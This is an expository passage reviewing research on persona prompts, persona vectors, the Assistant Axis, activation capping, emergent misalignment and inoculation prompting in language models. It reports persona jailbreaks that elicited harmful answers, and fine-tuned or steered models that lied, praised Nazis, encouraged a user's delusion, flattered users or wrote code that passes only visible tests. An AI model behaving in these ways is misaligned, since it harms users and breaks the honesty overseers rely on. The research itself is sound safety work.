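Kim and colleagues report measurable changes in the labels and, in other experiments, also in the evidence that models selected. They deliberately varied the emphasis of their prompts, so their results suggest that some apparent paraphrases set slightly different tasks, as Riasat's two gene prompts did. The results do not show that models are sensitive to true paraphrases. The difference in tasks could also explain why adding explicit directions makes answers more stable, since a precise request fits fewer tasks. Framing, an idea from research on how people understand language, here describes a pattern in the outputs and does not identify a mechanism inside the model.

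### Prompts that work without making sense

Some prompts work even though a person would find them irrelevant, misleading or unreadable. Webson and Pavlick (2022), cited by Su and colleagues, found that models could perform well even with nonsensical instructions. Models learned a task from a small number of examples about as fast with many of the irrelevant or misleading instructions as with sensible ones. One explanation is that the examples already made the task clear, so the instruction added little. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about prompts that contain only an instruction.

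Melamed and colleagues (2023) used an optimisation program to search for token sequences that make a model respond much as it does to an ordinary prompt. Many of these sequences look like gibberish. This is the reverse of a paraphrase that changes the answer, because the response stays similar even when the prompt no longer makes sense to a reader. In the Taylor expansion, two prompts have similar effects if g · Δh is small for the tokens that matter, even if a person can't read one of them. A later section covers prompts that researchers optimise against a direction inside a model.

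These results show that people can't reliably tell which prompts a model will treat alike by how similar the prompts seem to them. They don't show that models ignore meaning. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the character separating the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on MMLU rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. The model apparently used the information in that line, although comparing it with an uninformative line of the same length would make the evidence stronger.

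A sensible instruction can also work less well than expected. In the English part of their experiment, Awuni and colleagues sometimes asked models to check the question independently before answering. The table shows how often models that had first answered correctly then chose the wrong option.

| | Message suggested the wrong option | Message called it correct |
|---|---|---|
| No request to check | 54.1% | 74.7% |
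| Request to check | 26.8% | 67.0% |

The request halved the error rate when the message only suggested the wrong answer, but lowered it by less than 8 points when the message stated that the wrong answer was correct. A user would most need the model to check in the second case.

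## What changes inside a model when it is given a persona?

A persona instruction adds a few tokens to the prompt, which changes the activations at later positions. Researchers have found that part of this change follows consistent directions. How far the activations lie along such a direction helps predict the character of the answer, and adding the direction to the activations can produce a trait that isn't mentioned in the prompt. But these directions explain only part of a persona's effect, and researchers know much less about how the words "You are a lawyer" shift activations along them.

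### How to compute a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations for one character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed an automated way to compute one from a short description of the trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises their experiments, which used two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They concentrated on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts. As Lambert describes it, the method has four steps:

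1. A language model writes pairs of system prompts based on the description. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other asks the model to avoid it.
2. The model under study answers questions with both kinds of prompt.
3. At one layer, the researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, which gives one vector per answer.
4. They average these vectors over the answers that show the trait, do the same for the answers that avoid it, and subtract the second average from the first.

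In symbols:

v = (1 ÷ n₊) × Σ a₊ − (1 ÷ n₋) × Σ a₋

Here a₊ is the vector for an answer that shows the trait, a₋ is the vector for one that avoids it, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of each kind of answer. The researchers choose the layer where steering with v has the strongest effect.

An answer's topic and grammar also affect its activations. The subtraction mostly cancels these effects if both sets of answers have similar topics and grammar, but any other consistent difference between the sets stays in the vector. For example, if the flattering answers are also longer, the vector may partly represent length.

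Steering with the vector means adding a multiple of it to the activation at that layer each time the model produces a token:

h' = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that a researcher wanted a vector for flattery. All the figures here are invented.

| Answer | Activation | Average of the pair |
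|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer 1 | (5, 6) | |
| Flattering answer 2 | (3, 4) | (4, 5) |
| Plain answer 1 | (2, 0) | |
| Plain answer 2 | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

The persona vector is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

To measure flattery in a new activation, the researcher projects it onto the vector by taking the dot product and dividing by the vector's length. For the activation (2, 1):

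projection = (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2

Flattering answers have an average projection of 6.4 and plain answers 1.4, so the new activation is much closer to the plain answers. The next table shows how steering changes this activation.

| α | Activation after steering | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | 4.5 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 7 |

Setting α to 1 moves the activation by the whole distance between the two averages, which here takes it past the average flattering answer. Steering changes only the part of the activation along v, so the part at right angles to v, (0.8, −0.6), is the same in every row.

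Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use this kind of projection to score a model's personality. They calculate how far its activation with a neutral prompt lies along the line between the two averages:

share = ((neutral activation − average without the trait) · v) ÷ (v · v)

If (2, 1) were the neutral activation in the example, the share would be 3 ÷ 25, or 12%. If a judge had given the plain answers an average of 10 for flattery and the flattering ones 90, the estimate would be 10 + 0.12 × 80 = 19.6. Ma and colleagues report that such scores change less with the wording of the test than questionnaire scores do. A stable score can still be wrong, and this one depends on the trait increasing linearly along v, which their mathematical results assume is approximately true.

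### Predicting and producing a trait

Chen and colleagues tested whether a persona vector predicts behaviour by pairing various questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Before the model wrote any of its answer, they projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector. Anthropic reports that answers tended to show more of the trait when the projection was higher, for evil, sycophancy and made-up facts.

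This is a fairly easy test, since some of the prompts openly encouraged the trait and a person could have made the same prediction by reading them. A harder test would be to use the projection to predict which of several answers to the same system prompt would be flattering.

Steering gives stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect. When Chen and colleagues added the "evil" vector, the model began to describe unethical acts. The sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the third vector made it invent information. In Lambert's description, an "evil" model gives slightly less ethical advice at a steering strength (α) of 0.5, suggests manipulation at 1.5, and writes extreme and harmful content at 2.5. He adds that nobody has firmly established how large α can usefully be.

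Lambert also describes work by Feng and colleagues (2026), who computed ten vectors for the Big Five, a standard model of human personality. Each of the model's five dimensions had one vector for each end, such as outgoing and solitary. For nine of the ten vectors, measured personality scores changed almost linearly with α (R² above 0.94). The outgoing and solitary vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.84 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions). Vectors for different dimensions were nearly at right angles to each other.

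Steering can also damage other abilities. Chen and colleagues subtracted a persona vector to undo an unwanted trait that a model had acquired in further training. This weakened the trait but could also lower the model's accuracy on MMLU.

These experiments show that a direction can produce a trait, but they don't show that an ordinary persona instruction produces it through the same mechanism.

### The Assistant Axis

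In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for hundreds of roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and looked at where each model's default persona, the Assistant, falls among them.

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model checked whether each answer fully took on the role, or showed some of it while still identifying itself as an AI. They discarded answers that did neither, then averaged the middle-layer activations for each role, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

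They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors, depending on the model. These directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chat answers. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

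The main direction was similar in all three models. The table gives some of the roles at each end.

| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

Lu and colleagues next projected the model's default answers onto this direction. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from the end with the engineers and evaluators. On the next nine directions it was nearer the middle, at least 0.27 from either end. The default answers were not used to find the direction, so their extreme position is informative. However, the analysis mixed full and partial role-play, so the direction may partly reflect whether the model still called itself an AI.

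The researchers defined the Assistant Axis itself by subtraction, as with a persona vector:

Assistant Axis = average activation of default answers − average of the full role-play vectors

At the middle layer, the direction computed by subtraction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction in all three models. The paper recommends using subtraction for other models because their main direction might represent something else.

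Steering along the axis changed how readily a model took on a role. Without steering, Qwen named its developer, Alibaba, when asked where it came from, even when the system prompt told it to be an economist. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering along the axis also affected safety. Lu and colleagues tried to get around the model's safety training with 1,100 jailbreak prompts, each giving it a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without the persona. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate, mostly because the model redirected the conversation to a harmless answer instead of refusing.

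### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues also found signs of the axis in base models. When they gave the base version of Gemma answers written by the post-trained version, the main directions in the two versions' activations were nearly identical. This shows that the base model distinguishes the roles in similar ways when processing the same text, but not that it uses those distinctions when it writes.

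To test that, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they added the axis from post-trained models to the activations of base versions of Gemma and Llama as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professions such as therapist and consultant, and less often described a religious purpose. With the opening "I would describe myself as", the models more often listed agreeable traits such as friendly and helpful.

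The Assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model learned in pre-training, as Marks and colleagues' persona selection model predicts. Post-training would then have added other associations, such as being an AI.

### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean movement away from the Assistant end of the axis during a conversation. They had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 of each kind and up to 15 turns per conversation. The models under study had no system prompt. Their activations stayed in the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help. The activations moved far towards the other end in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical conversations about AI.

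The latest message mattered most to the model's position, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual build-up. A numerical summary of that message's meaning accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next answer, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

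In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice while its activations were far from the Assistant persona. After the user asked several practical questions about investing, the activations returned to their usual range. Qwen then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

Position on the axis only moderately predicts harmful answers. When a model had played a role in one turn and received a harmful request in the next, its earlier position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The axis measures distance from the default persona but gives little information about which persona has replaced it. Angels and demons, for example, were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

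### Activation capping

Activation capping is a form of steering that acts only when an activation has moved too far from the Assistant. Its formula is:

h' = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection h · v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

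Suppose the direction in the earlier example were the Assistant Axis. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.6, 0.8). With τ = 3, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so capping adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. The activation (4, 5) has a projection of 6.4, which is already above 3, so capping leaves it unchanged.

Lu and colleagues applied capping at several neighbouring layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The steady benchmark scores are more notable because the researchers set τ near the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers, so capping probably changed many activations in harmless answers too.

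The 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and reported the best one, apparently using the same tests to choose it and to measure it, so the figure has the same bias as the result for the best of the eleven emotional sentences. Given the starting rates, even a 60% reduction would leave a harmful answer rate of at least a quarter.

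Capping also helped in a few long conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen's reply included "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, its reply to the same messages was more cautious and did not encourage the delusion.

None of the four benchmarks measured how well a capped model can play a character or write in an unusual voice, and a novelist might want the movement that capping prevents. The study also relied on simulated users and didn't include the largest commercial models or models that reason at length before answering.

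### Persona effects outside the expected direction

If a trait corresponded to one direction in a model's activations, a persona that changed the trait should move the activations along that direction. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for empathy and found little such movement.

Ha and colleagues divided empathy in supportive conversations into emotional reactions (acknowledging feelings), interpretations (showing understanding of the situation) and explorations (asking about it). Automatic classifiers scored each on a scale from 0 to 2. For each kind, the researchers computed a direction by comparing 100 human replies that showed it with 100 that did not. They then compared the effects of steering along these directions with those of persona prompts in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives changes in average scores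 for Llama-3.1-8B. The persona rows show the difference from the prompt "You are a person".

| Change | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards emotional reactions (α = 1) | +0.08 | −0.15 | +0.01 |
| Steering towards explorations (α = 1) | −0.23 | −0.06 | +0.57 |
| "Empathetic person" | +0.18 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| "Cynical person" | −0.55 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
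| "Psychotherapist" | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| "Engineer" | −0.18 | +0.21 | 0.00 |

Steering changed the targeted behavior but affected others too. Making the model ask more questions also made it acknowledge feelings less, possibly because the questions took up space in the reply. In all three models, the direction for interpretations pointed partly against the directions for questions and acknowledging feelings, so the three directions could not serve as separate controls.

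Some persona prompts, such as the cynical and empathetic ones, changed emotional reactions more than steering with α = 1 did. Across the three models, the cynical persona lowered the emotional reaction score by as much as 0.74. Yet no persona moved the activations far along the steering direction; their cosine similarity with it changed by at most 0.055. When the researchers steered Llama and Mistral, the score and the similarity changed together. Qwen's similarity changed little even with steering, so its result is harder to interpret.

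In the two-number example, a persona could move the activation from (2, 1) to (6, −2). This shift of (4, −3) has a length of 5, but its dot product with the flattery vector (3, 4) is 12 − 12 = 0, so the activation's projection onto that vector would stay the same.

Ha and colleagues measured how much of the real shifts the three empathy directions captured together:

share captured = (length of the shift within the three directions)² ÷ (length of the whole shift)²

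On average, the empathy directions accounted for 2.6% to 3.1% of the squared length of the shift, depending on the model. At 3%, the part of the shift within those directions is about 17% as long as the whole shift. If the shift were equally likely to point anywhere in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, three random directions would capture less than 0.1% of its squared length. The persona prompts therefore moved activations somewhat along the empathy directions, but mostly along other directions.

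The 3% figure alone is weaker evidence than it may seem. An "engineer" persona also changes vocabulary and subject matter, so most of its shift may have nothing to do with empathy. The comparison between scores and similarity is more relevant, but Ha and colleagues computed the directions from the last token of human-written replies and measured persona shifts over all the tokens of the model's replies. Vectors computed from the model's own replies might have matched better.

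A stronger test would remove the empathy directions while the model plays the cynical persona. If its replies stayed just as cold, something other than those directions must be causing the coldness. For now, the cynical persona is a partial exception to the general result, because the score and the direction moved together most clearly for that persona. A persona that names a trait may depend on that trait's direction more than one that names a job or a social group.

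### How many directions do personas use?

Roles with different labels can have similar directions inside a model. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) applied Chen and colleagues' method to eight problem-solving roles, such as planner, solver and verifier, in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* They used a measure that would equal 8 if all the directions were independent and equally strong. It was between 1.9 and 3.7 in the four models they tested, so the eight vectors overlapped a great deal.

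Herrmann and colleagues also included a control that many such studies lack. They used projections onto the eight persona vectors to predict whether a model's answer was correct, then repeated this with random directions. The persona vectors did not clearly predict better than the random directions. A projection can therefore predict behaviour for reasons unrelated to the vector's name.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used a related measure to study how further training changes personas. They compared three versions of Qwen3-235B: the original, one trained on insecure computer code and one trained on secure code. Training on insecure code is known to make models behave badly on unrelated questions as well, an effect called emergent misalignment, which the next section covers. They gave each version 1,000 persona prompts and recorded the activation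 at the last token of each prompt. For each layer, they calculated the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λ)² ÷ Σ λ²

Each λ measures the variation along one principal direction. If four directions have equal variation (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If one direction dominates (7, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 100 ÷ 52, or about 1.9.

At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code version than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points greater than in the secure-code version. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two retrained versions differed by only half a point. The ratio depends only on differences between personas, so moving every persona by the same amount in an "evil" direction would not change it. The training must also have changed how the personas relate to one another. But the effect is small outside the final layers and comes from one training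 run of each kind.

### From the words to the direction

Researchers can use a direction in a model's activations to read or change a trait. To explain the effect of "You are a lawyer", they would also need to trace how attention heads and MLPs use those words to change the answer. Several studies have examined parts of this process.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, studied where a persona's effect begins inside the model. They told Llama 3.2 1B that it was a particular kind of student, such as "good" or "Asian", and asked it MMLU questions. For each pair of personas, they selected questions that the model answered correctly with one and incorrectly with the other. They then copied activations from the successful run into the unsuccessful one.

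The early MLPs (layers 1 to 3) and the middle attention layers (9 to 11) had the largest effects. Copying the first MLP's output only at the word that named the persona worked almost as well as copying it at every position. Since the early MLPs hardly affected the output directly, their influence must have passed through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs add meaning to the persona word and the middle attention layers then use that meaning. In support of this, replacing the early MLP outputs with those for a persona such as "good student" made several attention heads attend less to words for race or colour.

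The first MLP's importance is not very surprising, because the two prompts differ in only one word and the difference has to start there. The effects were also small. The probability of the correct answer was, on average, only 0.27 percentage points lower for personas with negative labels than for those with positive labels.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) calculates how much each attention head contributes to a persona vector by taking the dot product of the two. A few heads contributed much more than the rest, such as heads 3, 5 and 28 in a Qwen model and heads 24, 30 and 32 in a Llama model. Steering these heads individually changed the persona, though their importance varied with the trait. This links a persona vector to specific heads, but not to the words in the prompt that activate them.

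Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied how a persona combines with a task in three models with up to 3 billion parameters. The eight longer personas included a lawyer, a doctor and an engineer. For each combination, Xu compared four prompts: one with a neutral persona and task, one with only the persona changed, one with only the task changed, and one with both changed. The neutral activation served as the baseline for three differences:

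Δ(persona) = persona only − neutral

Δ(task) = task only − neutral

Δ(both) = persona and task − neutral

If personas and tasks combined by addition, Δ(both) would equal Δ(persona) + Δ(task). Near the start of the answer, the two sides of this equation pointed in roughly the same direction. At layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, their cosine similarity was 0.82 for the longer personas. In the early and middle layers, replacing the real activation with the sum also changed the next ten tokens' probabilities very little.

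The small effect of this replacement is weaker evidence than the similarity, because the persona text was still in the prompt and the model could use it at later positions whatever the researcher did to one activation. Xu's results support this reading. The next table shows how often 24 answers of 80 tokens each contained an expression typical of the persona, such as "single point of failure" for the engineer.

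| Prompt and intervention | Answers with a typical expression |
|---|---|
| Persona in the prompt, no intervention | 16 of 24 |
| Persona in the prompt, sum substituted at one position | 14 of 24 |
| Persona in the prompt, persona difference subtracted at one position | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's contribution at the last position of the prompt made almost no difference, but deleting the persona's text removed nearly all the typical expressions.

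Xu also tried the reverse, removing the persona text and inserting an activation from the real persona prompt at the last position of the new prompt. He measured the result with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence from the answers with the full persona was 3.05 without the insertion and 2.64 with it. Inserting the sum at nine layers did no better, at 3.01. Xu concludes that during a longer answer, the model keeps getting the persona by attending to the persona text.

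A preliminary experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests something similar for conversations. Capping activations along the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing changed the persona of its answers, but activations at the user's words were much the same with and without capping. The persona therefore did not seem to remain active while the model processed the user's messages. Attention to the model's earlier answers may bring the persona back when the model starts to write again.

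These results fit the success of steering, which usually adds a vector at every new token and so keeps supplying information that would otherwise come from the prompt through attention. Xu's insertion acted at a single position and closed only a small part of the gap to the full persona.

These findings suggest a plausible path in which early MLPs add meaning to the persona words, attention heads at later positions copy some of that information, and the result includes a shift along directions such as the Assistant Axis. But the findings come from different models and personas, and none of these studies traces one instruction all the way to an answer. To do that for "You are a lawyer", researchers could replace the internal features for "lawyer" with those for "doctor", as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for Texas and California. They would then check which heads carry the change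 and whether the advice turns from legal to medical.

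## Can a persona instruction used in training affect answers given without it?

A persona instruction in an ordinary prompt affects answers only while it remains in the context. Training a model on answers given under a persona changes its weights, so a habit learned under that persona can also appear in answers given without it. Experiments suggest that a habit spreads less if the training prompt explicitly asks for it, although a similar prompt can later bring the habit back.

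### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The prompt asked for playful language, but the parts OpenAI published do not mention goblins or other creatures.

OpenAI first measured the habit after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was too familiar. "Goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. With GPT-5.4, in March 2026, the company noticed a larger rise and traced much of it to one setting. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Its mentions per response therefore exceeded those of all other responses by a factor of:

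(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Still, a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to follow the personality prompt. In this method, the model writes answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The company compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. If these words had no effect on the reward, this would happen in about half of the datasets. The percentage does not show how much higher the scores were.

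OpenAI proposes that the habit then grew through a loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of those answers mention goblins.
3. Training makes goblins more common in the answers the model writes.
4. OpenAI reuses some of these answers as example answers for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to mention goblins.

The fourth step could directly spread the habit beyond the persona if OpenAI removed the Nerdy prompt before reusing the answers. OpenAI does not report whether it did.

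OpenAI's measurements support some of this account. Besides the word counts and reward scores, OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the rate tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it would also about triple without it, such as from 0.03% to 0.09%. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

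The claim that the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit is an inference. Another reward, or training data shared by both conditions, could also have raised both rates together. To test the loop, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models without the Nerdy reward or without the reused answers, and it reports no such experiment.

The habit continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words.

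OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the model was never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction appeared twice. It did not change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it for users who want the references to goblins back.

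### Insecure code and the "toxic persona"

Emergent misalignment is a more serious example of such spread. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not warn of them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

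Costa and Vicente reproduced the effect in four models. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned behaviour.

| Model | Before further training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
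| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their fall probably comes from the further training itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model's activations to compare GPT-4o's features before and after harmful training. One feature was most active on pre-training passages that quoted morally questionable characters. In real chats, it activated strongly on jailbreaks that try to give the assistant a different persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

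They then tested the feature by steering with it, and of the features they examined, it was the most effective at making the original model misaligned. Costa and Vicente note that steering with it can also suppress emergent misalignment. The feature is therefore a cause of the behaviour, though other features may contribute.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and lowered the rate in misaligned models to nearly its original level. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features come from characters in the pre-training text, but testing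 this directly would require removing such stories before training.

As the activations described in the previous section suggested, training on insecure code does more than shift every persona in one direction. It also seems to have made all sorts of personas more extreme. Costa and Vicente also had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas. The share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code.

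In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the answers were the same, the difference must have come from the requests.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

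Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. When training answers show both a useful trait and an unwanted one, a developer adds an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

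In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They varied the system prompt during training, then tested the models on other questions with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise."

| System prompt during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
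| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

When trained with the neutral prompt, the model mostly learned both traits together. When trained with either of the other prompts, it mostly showed only the trait that the prompt had not mentioned, even though no training answer had shown that trait alone. The result also depended on the test prompt, as the 75% fell to 35% without "Be concise".

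Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. The mathematics of fine-tuning supports this. Training tries to reduce the loss, which for each token of the example answer is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives that token. Because a softmax produces P, the loss changes with the token's score at the rate:

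d(loss) ÷ d(score) = P − 1

Training therefore pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − P. The next table uses invented figures and treats the language and the capitals as two separate choices.

| Trait of the answer | P, neutral prompt | Push | P, prompt asks for Spanish | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Capitals | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the training prompt asks for Spanish, the model already answers in Spanish, so training barely increases its tendency to do so. The model still learns to write in capital letters almost as strongly as it would without that instruction.

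The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that prompt, the model rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions. The same prompt worked for two other datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt.

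The prompt's wording had to describe the behaviour. A prompt stating that the model's code often has a subtle error protected against broad misalignment, but a placebo prompt with nearly the same text and no mention of errors did not. Prompts with the word "malicious" almost eliminated the misalignment, while "You are evil" had much less effect.

A persona's name can serve as the instruction if the model already associates it with the trait. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers. If these came with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model started to answer in German as Bob too, but if they came with "You are Alice", it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, so that the model had not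 learned to link "Alice" with German, her name no longer stopped German from spreading.

### Which instructions work best?

Wichers and colleagues tested whether an instruction works better in training if it produces the unwanted behaviour before training. For each task, they tried several instructions and calculated the correlation between how strongly each one produced the behaviour beforehand and how well it worked in training.

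| Model and task | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, Python problems | Code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2B, greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-7B base, replies on Reddit | Harassment | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, restaurant reviews | Rating reviews higher if they mention ambience | 0.90 |

These correlations support the idea that an effective instruction makes the trait less surprising. But they are based on only a few instructions per task, some of which were neutral or unrelated.

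The results for Qwen2-7B base on the Python problems fit the idea less well. None of the instructions made the model cheat before training, probably because a base model has not learned to follow instructions, yet inoculation still worked. Although every training example contained a cheating solution, the model produced correct solutions more often after training with two of the four instructions than it had before training. The instructions may have raised the probability of cheating too little to affect its answers, or the model may have learned during training to link them with cheating.

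The effect depends on what the training prompt says, not just on whether it differs from the test prompt. Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse than requests to cheat. Small wording changes also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced Gemma's tendency to agree with wrong answers far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did.

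The method requires the model to follow the instruction, which safety training can prevent. A later study, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), reports that many of its instructions failed to produce harmful advice before training, possibly because the models refused. The best of the ten wordings it tried was a persona instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

### When the behaviour returns

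Inoculation often ties a behaviour to certain prompts rather than removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and then tried other system prompts. Even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, though it had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Depending on the system prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time.

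Another experiment used 90 examples whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary ones. A model trained on this data answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in the same format as the examples. Ten other models were trained with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never gave that name without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. With "When roleplaying, be funny!" instead, the rate ranged from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led to answers of "Hitler".

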